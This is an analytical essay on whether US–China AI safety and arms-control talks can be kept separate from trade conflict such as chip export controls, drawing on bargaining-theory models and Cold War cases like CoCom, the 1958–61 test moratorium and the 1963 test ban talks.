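# Linkage and compartmentalization: whether arms control and AI safety talks can be kept apart from trade conflict

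## Linkage, compartmentalization and the question they raise

Rival governments often negotiate about dangerous weapons or technologies while restricting each other's trade. The United States and China did both in one week of November 2026. On Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting, through data centres in third countries, the advanced American chips they may not buy. On Thursday 19 November, President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI) (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Companies train and run AI on the chips covered by Monday's rule. Can an agreement about the dangers of AI last while one side keeps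 tightening limits on the other's access to the hardware?

The question is much older than AI. Western governments embargoed strategic goods to the Soviet Union for four decades and, for much of that time, also negotiated with Moscow about nuclear weapons. They sometimes linked the two and sometimes tried hard to keep them apart.

### Tying matters together, keeping them apart

*Linkage* means making progress on one matter depend on the other side's conduct or concessions on another. In the early 1970s, President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger linked progress in strategic nuclear arms talks to Soviet restraint in Berlin and Eastern Europe, according to E-International Relations' *From Linkage to East Asia*.

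*Compartmentalization* means negotiating or carrying out an agreement on one matter regardless of what happens on others. Bessent was compartmentalizing when he told CNBC that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries.

*Spillover* is harm that a trade or political conflict does to an agreement when no one has chosen to link the two. For instance, inspectors might miss a visit to a missile base because a sanction has grounded the only airline that flies there.

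Linkage and compartmentalization are policies that a government can adopt, drop or apply selectively. Spillover happens without a government choosing it, and can occur even when the government sincerely wants to keep its agreements out of the dispute.

### Tactical and substantive linkage

Suppose a government refuses to sign a missile treaty until its rival buys more of its wheat. Wheat has nothing to do with missiles, but the government thinks the rival wants the treaty badly enough to buy more wheat. Joining unrelated issues like this to gain bargaining leverage is called *tactical linkage*.

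Suppose two governments agree to limit how powerful their companies' AI systems can be, and one of them controls the sale of the best chips. The number of chips the other country can get affects how powerful a system it could train. Every change in the export rules therefore changes how much that country gives up by accepting the limit. This is *substantive linkage*, a factual connection in which action on one matter changes the other whether or not anyone wants it to.

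The difference between tactical and substantive linkage matters most when somebody tries to undo the link. A government can end a tactical linkage by withdrawing its demand, which leaves the missile treaty as it was before it was tied to wheat. Neither an announcement nor the kind of exemption that fixes most spillover will end a substantive linkage. Officials can let the inspectors' plane through, but they cannot exempt an AI agreement from the effect of chips on AI.

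Negotiators can choose their subject with care. A *narrow agreement* deals with one defined risk or activity and does not try to settle the wider rivalry. The understanding on military AI is narrow because a country can keep a human in charge of major military operations whether it has many advanced chips or few. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) reports that Bessent has also described plans for the two countries to exchange practices for evaluating advanced AI models before release. That subject is closer to what the two countries dispute, because a method for testing a model's most dangerous abilities may reveal something about those abilities to a rival.

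Bessent's own remarks show how hard it is to separate AI safety cleanly from trade conflict. In the CNBC interview he also argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. On that argument the lead is a safety measure, and so, presumably, are the chip controls that help to preserve it. Unlike wheat, AI is a *contested technology*, one whose possession is the object of both the rivalry and the trade restrictions.

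### Arms control and the instruments of trade conflict

*Arms control* is cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons or the risk of war. It includes treaties that cap the number of missiles on each side and simpler arrangements such as telephone hotlines and advance notice of test launches. It does not have to end in disarmament. Most of the more ambitious agreements depend on *verification*, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps its word. Satellites can do some of the checking, but inspectors have to travel, so their work can be affected by whatever else is going on between the two countries.

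Some of the recent US–China plans on AI are also arms control by this broad definition. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026: *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Bessent's plans include a direct channel, similar to a hotline, for each government to alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

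The mildest trade instrument is usually the *tariff*, a tax on imports that makes foreign goods more expensive without forbidding them. Governments impose tariffs to protect domestic producers, raise revenue, and have something to bargain with. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their countries were observing a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials were also working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of non-strategic imports in each direction.

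*Export controls* are government limits on selling or transferring specified goods, technology or services abroad. Sellers typically apply for a licence, and officials decide based on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. In November 2026 the most advanced AI chip that China could buy under licence was, by Bessent's account, the H200, from the second tier of the American chipmaker Nvidia's range. But a Chinese company could use better chips without importing them by renting time on machines in Malaysia, for example. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the new rule aims to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions in this way. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, among other countries, must now identify their end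 users. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) explains that chip sellers also face additional licensing requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

China also restricts exports, and in April 2025 it put limits on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, among other things. IANS cites an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which found that the United States imported an average of 76.8 tonnes a month of the covered compounds and metals from China before the restrictions. Between November 2025 and September 2026 the average was 19.3 tonnes, about three quarters less. Most of that period came after the two governments had begun to repair their relations.

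*Sanctions* are economic penalties meant to punish or change another state's conduct. A government may freeze a foreign official's assets, forbid its banks to deal with a foreign bank, or refuse to buy a country's oil. *Decoupling*, which is broader, is the deliberate reduction of trade, investment and technology ties between two economies. Bessent has denied that Washington wants to decouple and says it aims to "de-risk" instead, though de-risking also means buying and selling less of whatever seems dangerous to depend on.

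### Embargoes and penalties

News coverage tends to blur the distinctions among these measures. A government that embargoes strategic goods wants to keep a capability out of a rival's hands. CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated the embargo on strategic goods to communist states from 1949–50 to 1994, existed for that purpose. Such an embargo doesn't need a particular offence to justify it, and good behaviour doesn't end it, because a machine tool that can make submarine propellers is just as useful to a rival however that rival behaves.

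A government that penalizes conduct such as an invasion or a nuclear programme wants it to stop. It names the offence and promises, at least in principle, to lift the penalty when the offence ends.

This affects how useful each measure is in negotiations. A penalty is imposed with a condition for lifting it, and lifting it once the other side meets that condition counts as success. An embargo has no such condition. A government that relaxes one in exchange for something else hands over a capability it had called too dangerous to sell, so it needs to be sure that what it gets is worth more. This is why American advocates of a tougher China policy were alarmed before the Shenzhen meeting that Trump might reverse the new chip restrictions or bargain with them. IANS, which relays the concern from the *New York Times*, adds that it is not evidence that Trump meant to do so.

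*From Linkage to East Asia* proposes that the United States, Japan and South Korea automatically suspend exports of advanced chips to Chinese firms if Beijing steps up its coercion in the Taiwan Strait or the East China Sea. That would turn an export control into a penalty for conduct, and the three governments would presumably have to allow sales again if the coercion stopped.

### Three routes from a trade conflict to a security agreement

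A trade conflict can affect a security agreement through a *demand*. One government asks for a trade concession in return for signing the security agreement, or for a security concession in return for signing a trade agreement. The demand may be public, or an official may make it privately and deny it afterwards. Either way, the other side has been told the terms and can accept, refuse or bargain.

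A government angry about a new tariff or export control may also *retaliate* by suspending talks on another subject. Talks are a convenient target because suspending them does not close factories or empty shops at home. The government need not demand a concession in exchange for resuming them. Its purpose may be to show displeasure or to deter the other side from taking similar measures in the future.

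The expectation of retaliation alone can have an effect. In the week before the November rule, Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting exports of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting them to China. The Associated Press reported that Trump then suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the wish to protect the relationship delayed a security measure without Beijing having to suspend or threaten anything.

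The remaining route is *obstruction*, in which a restriction physically gets in the way of the agreement. The usual points of failure are dull ones:

- **Visas.** An inspector or delegate cannot enter the country.
- **Flights.** Closed airspace or a grounded airline keeps a team from arriving within the time that the treaty allows.
- **Payments.** A bank refuses to transfer a treaty body's fees because it fears breaking sanctions.
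- **Equipment.** A detector needs an export licence that nobody has issued. In an AI agreement the missing item could be the chips or software on which evaluators run their tests.

All of this can happen without anyone intending it, in which case it is spillover, and officials who notice the problem and want the agreement to work can usually write an exemption. But a government looking for a way out of an agreement can point to a real obstacle that it could remove and choose not to remove it. From outside, this looks much like spillover.

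Security talks also fail for reasons unrelated to trade. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi, at the talks there, called for the technology to remain under human control. Repealing every tariff and chip control between the two countries would not end their disagreement over regulation. If an AI dialogue stalls during a trade conflict, the timing alone is therefore weak evidence that the conflict caused it. Better evidence would be a stated demand, a suspension that a government announces as its response to a particular measure, or a specific visa that was never issued.

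### The case for linkage and the case for compartmentalization

The first argument for linkage is that it gives a government leverage. An arms agreement gives a rival things it values, such as relief from the cost of an arms race and recognition as an equal. A government that grants these without asking for anything on other issues wastes a chance to influence the rival. It may also reward bad conduct, since a rival that can invade a neighbour and sign a treaty a few months later learns that the invasion did not hurt its position in the arms talks.

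*From Linkage to East Asia* applies this reasoning to China, Russia and North Korea, which it argues benefit from the gaps between issues. It proposes a system in which a provocation in one arena brings consequences in another. As a precedent, it cites the Nixon administration's warning to Moscow during the 1973 Yom Kippur War that larger arms shipments to the Arab states would mean the collapse of détente, the relaxation of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union. It concedes that linkage was "far from flawless" and did not prevent the Soviet interventions in Angola and Afghanistan.

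The argument for compartmentalization is that two countries still share dangers when relations between them are bad. A false alarm on a radar screen is more likely to start a war when each side already expects the worst of the other, so a government most needs to talk when it is least inclined to. If it insists on good conduct first, it will get agreements when they matter least. Two great powers also always have some dispute in progress, and if each agreement depends on every other dispute, a single dispute can end all the agreements.

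Xi similarly said at the White House in September 2026 that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, and that they can work together to prevent its misuse. In the same talks, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), he urged them to use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". That sounds like a complaint about the chip controls, though in Xinhua's account he did not name them. If it was one, he asked for safety cooperation and looser restrictions in the same talks, and so did not fully separate the two issues.

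The cases for linkage and compartmentalization each depend on an assumption about what the parties want, and bargaining theorists have tried to work out formally when such assumptions hold. Linkage requires that the rival want the agreement more than the government withholding it does. Otherwise, walking away would hurt that government at least as much as its rival. Compartmentalization requires that neither side worry too much about *relative gains*, meaning how much it gains compared with its rival. Even if an agreement would make both governments safer, one may refuse to sign because it thinks the other would gain more.

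## What bargaining theory predicts about joining and separating issues

Governments often link two issues to try to get more than they could win on either alone. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, thought this was the motive behind most of the well-known linkages of their time, in which a country with an advantage in one area tried to extend it to others. They were more interested in a motive that doesn't require such an advantage. If each government wants something that the other can give up with little loss, a package deal can leave both better off, for the same reason that ordinary trade does.

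### When a package makes a deal and when it breaks one

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are considering a security agreement that is worth 5 to A but leaves B worse off by 2, perhaps because B has more missiles to give up. They are also considering a trade agreement that is worth 5 to B but leaves A worse off by 2. Each refuses the agreement that hurts it, but if they sign the two together, each ends up 3 ahead. In principle, A could pay B to accept the security agreement alone. But governments seldom settle disputes with cash, as Conconi (2001) points out in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, so a concession on another issue has to take the place of cash.

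Now suppose the security agreement is worth 3 to each side, so that both would sign it as it stands. B sees that A wants it and insists on a trade concession that leaves A worse off by 4 and B better off by 2. The package is worth 5 to B but −1 to A, so A walks away and both lose an agreement they wanted. Even if a refusal would end the talks, insisting is B's better choice whenever B thinks A is more than 60% likely to give in, because a 60% chance of 5 is worth as much as a certain 3. B misjudges how badly A wants the agreement, and rivals have good reason to hide this from each other.

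A might have accepted a smaller demand. If the concession reduced A's payoff by only 2, the package would leave A with 1 and B with 5, and A would presumably sign, though reluctantly.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treats the list of issues as something that negotiators choose, like the list of parties. Adding or removing an issue can create a *zone of possible agreement*, meaning a set of terms that both sides prefer to having no agreement. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or give most of the gains to the more powerful side. Sebenius warns that issues can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and that each added issue takes time, information and staff. Adding trade to arms control talks, for example, usually requires more officials, because those who know about missiles rarely know about tariffs.

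Negotiators also have to decide which issues belong together. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, distinguishes tactical from substantive linkage and adds *fragmented linkage*, in which governments sense that several problems are connected and want to avoid dealing with them piecemeal, but do not agree on how they are connected. For Haas, a lot depends on what the negotiators know, and a connection can exist for years before governments understand it well enough to bargain over it. Expert agreement can also be temporary. Haas thought there had been a consensus on nuclear energy in the 1950s and 1960s, when dissenters were few and had no part in policy, but that it had since broken down.

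Governments sometimes link issues more to keep their own side together than to influence opponents. Haas draws on Robert Rothstein's account of a 1970s plan to stabilize the prices of many raw materials at once. Rothstein thought the developing countries combined the commodities only to hold their large and varied coalition together. A president who ties an arms treaty to a trade demand may likewise be trying mainly to win the senators' votes he needs.

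### How one agreement can hold up another, or pull it down

No court can make a great power comply with an arms treaty, so the treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each side must do better by complying than by cheating. Economists often model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round, but both do worse when both cheat than when both cooperate. The prospect of losing cooperation in later rounds deters them from cheating.

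Let g be the one-time gain from cheating, and l the amount the cheat loses in every later period because the other side has stopped cooperating. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a government puts on a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. The future losses are δl + δ²l + δ³l and so on, which add up to δ/(1−δ) times l. The agreement holds if

g ≤ δ/(1−δ) × l

With δ = 0.8 the multiplier is 4, so losing 2 in every future period is as bad as losing 8 today.

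An arms agreement with g = 10 and l = 2 would fail, because cheating gains 10 and the later losses are worth only 8. A trade agreement with g = 4 and l = 2 would hold with 4 to spare. Suppose the two governments announce that a violation of either agreement will end both. A government that cheats might as well violate both at once, since the punishment is the same. It would gain 14 but lose 4 in every later period, which is worth 16, so both agreements hold. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, calls the surplus on the trade side "slack enforcing power". Linkage lets governments use this surplus to enforce an agreement that would fail on its own.

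Linking agreements can also undermine one that would hold by itself. Suppose the arms agreement is easier to keep, with g = 6 and l = 2, and would hold alone, but the governments have pooled it with the trade agreement. A tariff war then cuts the value of trade cooperation from 2 per period to 0.25. A government that cheats on both now gains 10 and loses 4 × 2.25, or 9, so the arms agreement collapses even though nothing about arms has changed.

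| Agreement | Gain from cheating (g) | Loss per period (l) | Total loss (4 × l) | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms, hard to keep | 10 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Trade, normal times | 4 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| These two pooled | 14 | 4 | 16 | Yes |
| Arms, easier to keep | 6 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Trade, in a tariff war | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | No |
| These two pooled | 10 | 2.25 | 9 | No |

In the second example, the arms agreement can survive some decline in the value of trade cooperation. Trade cooperation cannot sustain itself once its value falls below 1 per period, but the pooled agreements survive until that value falls below 0.5. Between those levels, the arms agreement sustains the trade agreement, and below 0.5 both fail.

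Impatience can also make a pool fail. If δ drops from 0.8 to 0.75, the multiplier falls from 4 to 3. The pool in the first example then fails because cheating would gain 14 and lose only 12. The trade agreement would have survived alone, since cheating on it would gain 4 and lose 6, but linkage makes it fail along with the weaker arms agreement.

In Spagnolo's model, two countries facing any number of issues can design their agreements however they like. Spagnolo finds that the best arrangement is usually a single agreement covering every issue, and that rules against linkage generally do harm because they stop governments from using spare enforcement power. Governments with this freedom could separate the agreements if trade relations worsened, so the collapse in the second example requires some rigidity that the model leaves out. For instance, a legislature may have written the link into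 law, or a leader may have repeated it in public so often that dropping it would look like surrender.

Spagnolo finds an exception when issues are complements, meaning that cheating on both at once brings more than cheating on each separately. Building extra missiles while cutting off the materials a rival needs to match them might be an example. Giving each issue to an independent agency can then help, because nobody can order both violations together. This favours separation only if the agencies are in fact independent, linkage would make that independence impossible, and neither issue has much more spare enforcement power than the other.

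Conconi looks at negotiations among several countries, using trade and pollution as her example. Making cooperation on trade conditional on cooperation on the environment works best when the environmental stakes are small compared with the gains from trade. When environmental compliance is expensive, a country may prefer to stay out of both agreements, and the condition prevents the remaining countries from responding flexibly. She therefore thinks separation may suit climate change, where the stakes are large. Her argument also seems to favour compartmentalizing nuclear arms control, where the stakes are large too, but only when more than two states are negotiating, because it depends on how the remaining countries regroup after one defects.

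Trade law does little to keep trade and security apart. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, drafted in 1947, lets a government restrict trade when it considers this necessary to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another international emergency. Conconi recounts that Sweden invoked national security in 1975 to defend a quota on imported footwear, arguing that its army might run short of boots in a war.

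### When the rival's gain counts as a loss

The arithmetic so far assumes that each government cares only about its own total. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco made the best-known case against that assumption. He argued that states that may one day fight each other also care about relative gains, because a partner that gains more from a deal may later become a stronger enemy.

One way to write this is to score an agreement as a government's own gain minus k times the gap, where the gap is the rival's gain minus its own and k measures how much the government cares about the gap. The package that gave A and B 3 each has no gap, so both governments accept it whatever k is. A's score for the package that gave A 1 and B 5 is 1 − 4k, so A refuses it if k exceeds 0.25.

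Linkage can sometimes solve this problem. Suppose a security agreement is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, and a trade agreement is worth 1 to A and 4 to B. Both sides gain from each agreement, but with k = 0.5 the side that gains less scores 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, and refuses. Together the agreements give each side 5 and leave no gap. This works only if the governments agree on roughly how much trade offsets how many missiles. The trade agreement must also leave the military balance unchanged, which is plausible for wheat but much less so for precision machine tools.

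### What the evidence from allies can show

The best statistical test of linkage between trade and security is Poast (2012), *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, which covers European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Earlier research had looked mostly at signed treaties, which alone can't show whether trade offers helped or were simply common. Poast collected data on failed negotiations and combined them with an existing database of alliance treaties. He then used matching to compare negotiations that included a trade offer with otherwise similar ones that didn't. Trade offers substantially increased the probability of an agreement.

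Matching can only account for differences that the researcher has measured. If governments tended to offer trade when they privately sensed that a deal was close, the offers would look more effective than they were. The bigger difficulty in applying the result to enemies is that a government benefits when a prospective ally grows richer, because the ally can bring more divisions to a common war. A rival's gain is a threat, so the same trade concession may make a security agreement less attractive to the side that grants it. Poast also studied offers, and a government can react much more calmly to an offer than to a demand.

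Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, examined American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade from 1970 to 1999. Japanese and European farm lobbies had fought off liberalization for decades. Davis found that Japan and the EU opened their agricultural markets more readily when an institution combined farm and industrial issues in a single negotiation. Industrial exporters then had a reason to lobby against the farmers, because the exporters would lose too if the farm talks failed. The institution made the link between the issues credible.

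This is harder to imagine between enemies. An exporter would have to believe that its access to the rival's market depended on an arms agreement, and no institution negotiates tariffs and warheads together. Lee narrows the claim further in *Organizing for Issue Linkage*. She studies environmental groups' positions on American trade agreements and argues that a link wins domestic support when the groups it is meant to please can enforce it. Their ability to do so depends partly on international organizations that can tell them who is complying.

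Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, used President Nixon's secret tapes and transcripts of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls to study how one leader decided when to link issues. Nixon owed his 1968 nomination partly to Southern politicians and had promised to protect the region's textile mills. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, had publicly promised to recover Okinawa, which the United States had held since the Second World War. In 1969 Nixon linked the return of Okinawa to limits on Japanese textile exports. Kissinger and Sato's envoy scripted a summit at which the leaders would raise the subjects on separate days and keep the textile bargain secret. Sato then struggled for almost two years to deliver the export limits. Japan accepted them on 15 October 1971, the deadline Nixon had set, and the US Senate approved the return of Okinawa on 10 November.

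Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea were also sending cheap textiles to the United States. In April 1971 Treasury Secretary John Connally suggested threatening to withdraw American troops if the exporters refused to limit their shipments. Nixon vetoed the idea, saying that threatening Taiwan would interfere with "another, much bigger game that we're playing". He was secretly preparing his opening to Beijing and did not want any sign of wavering over Taiwan to upset it. Canada's car exports were also causing trouble, but Nixon had no security leverage there, and the United States eventually gave up.

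Musgrave explains this pattern with a model in which a president proposes a policy and both Congress and a foreign government can veto it. Each of two policies is placed on a scale from 0, the foreign government's ideal, to 1, Congress's ideal, and the president prefers 0.5 on both. If current policy is 0.75 on the first issue and 0.25 on the second, Congress blocks any decrease on the first and the foreign government blocks any increase on the second. A package that moves both to 0.5 gives the president exactly what he wants, and both opponents accept it because it brings overall policy closer to each one's ideal, from a distance of 0.79 to 0.71. The president can also decline to propose a package that would spoil something he values more. Musgrave concludes that a leader's independence may matter less for forcing a link than for resisting one.

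Japan relied on American protection, and Washington held Okinawa, which Japan wanted back, so Nixon could come close to issuing an ultimatum. Musgrave also assumes that the players know each other's preferences, which was more realistic for Japan than it would have been for the Soviet Union. He infers from a remark on the tapes that the Americans were reading internal Japanese messages. The Taiwan decision is more relevant to bargaining between enemies than the Okinawa bargain is, because it rested on Nixon's priorities and his control of the agenda, which a president also has when dealing with a rival.

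Musgrave's reading of the Anglo-Japanese alliance of 1902–23 suggests that governments link trade and security only under certain conditions. Britain and Japan linked them in 1907–11, when Britain wanted better tariff treatment and Japan wanted support for its position in Manchuria and Korea. Before then, each had enough reason to want the alliance without a trade deal, and afterwards Britain had little left to offer.

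There is much less evidence on hostile states. *Spatial and Temporal Dynamics of Linkage Strategies in Arab–Israeli Water Negotiations* notes that scholars have written plenty of theory about linkage in talks over shared water but have done little to test it. In water talks, too, linking issues offers more chances of agreement but carries political costs.

### Three conditions for cooperation between rivals

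In *Working with the Adversary*, written for the American research organization CNA, McDonnell (2023) asked when and how competing great powers can manage nuclear risks together. He reviewed all the significant American attempts and chose three from the early Cold War: the Open Skies proposal of 1955, which failed at once; the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61, which held and then collapsed; and the US–Soviet bargain behind the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which succeeded. He compared them on seven points: the outcome, whether American officials thought cheating would be easy to hide, whether one side stood to gain an advantage, how far ahead the officials were looking, whether the two sides saw a common threat, whether the American agencies agreed among themselves, and whether more than two states decided the result.

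McDonnell found that three of these factors tracked success and failure most reliably. Cooperation between great powers is more likely to develop and last when

- neither side thinks relative gains are relevant,
- policymakers have long time horizons, and
- cheating is difficult to conceal.

President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal shows how the conditions work. It would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's military sites from aircraft. Cheating would have been obvious, since it would have meant refusing to let a plane fly. But the Soviets already knew where most American bases were, while the Americans knew little about the Soviet interior. Eisenhower had told the British that his country would lose nothing by the plan. Both governments were also trying to win over world opinion. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the proposal the evening Eisenhower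 made it.

The three conditions correspond closely to parts of the models. Indifference to relative gains is a low k, and a long time horizon is a high δ. Concealment reduces the expected punishment. In the arms agreement with g = 6 and l = 2, a cheater loses 8 if the other side is certain to notice. Otherwise, the expected loss is 8 times the chance of detection, and the agreement fails once that chance drops below 75%. Closer inspection raises the chance, but McDonnell warns that inspections can become a way to collect intelligence, which revives the worry about relative gains.

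Three cases are weak evidence. With seven questions and so few outcomes, other combinations of factors might fit nearly as well, and McDonnell had to judge many of the answers himself. He also notes that emotions can lead people to act differently from the models. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so a leader who feels cheated may retaliate much harder than is optimal in the models.

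McDonnell advises leaders to "de-link areas of possible cooperation from other issues". He argues that nuclear risks are grave enough to justify working with a government they are competing with or even fighting, and that leaders should accept the domestic political criticism. His example is the Johnson administration, which negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty with Moscow between 1964 and 1968 while sending, at the peak, more than 500,000 Americans to fight communism in Vietnam. This is a strong example of compartmentalization, but none of his seven questions covers whether the parties had linked the talks to other issues, so his advice rests more on this example and general theory than on his comparison of cases.

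### What to expect from the record

If McDonnell is right about relative gains, agreements that roughly preserve the balance of power should survive embargoes and sanctions fairly well, while those that shift it should struggle even without a trade conflict. An agreement that shifted the balance but lasted through years of economic conflict would be evidence against him. His condition on time horizons implies that agreements should also struggle when leaders want a quick propaganda victory or, by extension, no longer expect to deal with each other for long. If concealment matters as much as he says, agreements that satellites can monitor should hold up better during a dispute than those that depend on inspectors, whose visits a hostile government can obstruct.

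The predictions of the linkage models partly conflict with McDonnell's advice. An agreement that pools arms control with another issue should fail when the other issue's terms lose their value, even if both sides are still satisfied with the arms terms. A separate arms agreement should survive the same shock, which favours de-linking. But A and B would never have reached the package in which each gained 5 and lost 2 if they had insisted on separate talks. Where one side has no reason to accept the security terms by themselves, separate talks should produce no agreement, and a trade concession should bring that side to sign.

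## The Western embargo and the first nuclear agreements, 1949–1968

The United States and the Soviet Union paused their nuclear tests together in 1958. Between 1963 and 1968 they concluded four agreements: a hotline, a partial test ban, a treaty on outer space and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Throughout this period, the Western allies refused to sell Moscow goods that might strengthen its armed forces. The period is therefore a fair test of whether arms control can coexist with a trade conflict, although this conflict was unusually stable.

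### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, wrote in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the committee was not based on a treaty and that its members had probably never put their understanding in writing. The members kept the committee's work secret, partly because publicity might have forced some of them to leave.

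The committee kept three lists. The munitions list covered all military items, and the atomic energy list covered reactors, their components and sources of fissionable material. Most disputes were over the third, the industrial list, which held civilian goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Members agreed not to sell some of these goods without permission, sold others only in fixed quantities, and sold others freely as long as the exporting country watched how the buyer used them.

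A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked for an exception at CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris, where every member had to agree. Most requests were approved. In 1977 the committee rejected 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31. A government could also override a refusal by pleading its national interest, but this had happened only about a dozen times in thirty years. CoCom could not punish anyone, and each member enforced the lists under its own laws. In the early years, Washington's main leverage over the other members was aid. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped restricted goods to the communist states, though no president ever did so.

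The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. The members cut it from 265 to 170 in 1954 and from 181 to 118 in 1958, as tensions eased and the Europeans pressed for more trade. By August 1965 it had risen again to 161.

The superpowers had little trade left to lose. In 1962 the United States exported about $20 million of goods to the Soviet Union, around 0.1 per cent of its total exports. Western Europe had more at stake, since its two-way trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $2.5 billion in 1955.

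### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to start one. President Eisenhower was angry about the timing, but he accepted in August, after the American series was complete. As McDonnell recounts, both sides then hurried through as many tests as they could before the pause began in early November. The pause covered all tests, including underground ones, and rested on parallel announcements without inspection. The two governments meant to use the time to negotiate a permanent ban.

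Inspection was the main obstacle to a test ban. American scientists had expected to detect underground explosions as small as 5 kilotons (5,000 tons of TNT) from a distance, but data from their last tests of 1958 raised the figure to about 20. Washington now wanted inspectors who could visit suspicious sites, and more of them than Moscow would accept. When Khrushchev met President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, he would allow no more than three visits a year and renewed his threat to close off Western access to West Berlin. McDonnell argues that this belligerence persuaded Kennedy that a lasting ban was unattainable, after which each side mainly tried to blame the other. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, and the United States followed two weeks later.

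In McDonnell's account, neither side raised the embargo, although he was not looking for it. The dispute over Germany did enter the talks. In late July 1961, Khrushchev discussed nuclear tests and a German peace treaty in a single conversation with Kennedy's disarmament adviser, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961).

### A hotline and some advice about locks

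During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, urgent messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. Each side needed to encrypt its messages without showing the other how its ciphers worked. They settled on a Norwegian machine that was already on the market, with tapes of random characters as the key, and the embargo does not seem to have come up.

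The Kennedy administration also told Moscow about ways to keep nuclear weapons safe. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, later known as *permissive action links*, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could arm a warhead without the code. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, publicly described American precautions against accidental and unauthorized use, apparently hoping that the Soviet Union would take similar ones. The public record supports the claim that Washington shared the idea, but not that it handed over devices or designs.

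The United States risked little by sharing the idea, because a lock makes a Soviet warhead no more destructive and less likely to go off on the orders of a rogue officer. McDonnell lists nuclear safety among the subjects on which neither side gains much over the other. But McNaughton's openness didn't require Soviet agreement, so it is weaker evidence than a treaty would be on whether enemies can agree during an embargo.

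### The test ban talks in Moscow

Kennedy sent W. Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, to negotiate a test ban in July 1963. Khrushchev opened by refusing all inspections, including the two or three a year he had once accepted. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared American promises not to spy to those of a cat that swears it will eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. But Khrushchev was willing to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, would have preferred a complete ban but accepted this one. The dispute over inspections that had sunk the earlier talks was still unresolved, so the ban left out underground tests.

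The Soviet Union tried to link the test ban to a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Before the talks, American and British officials had agreed to seek a ban "untied" to any such pact, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. In Moscow, Harriman told Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko that the two drafts had nothing to do with each other. On the evening of 17 July he warned Washington that the Soviets might hold up the ban to get the pact, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Secretary of State Dean Rusk complained in his *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that even press reports of serious negotiations on a pact could cause trouble with the allies. Khrushchev eventually signed the ban without the pact.

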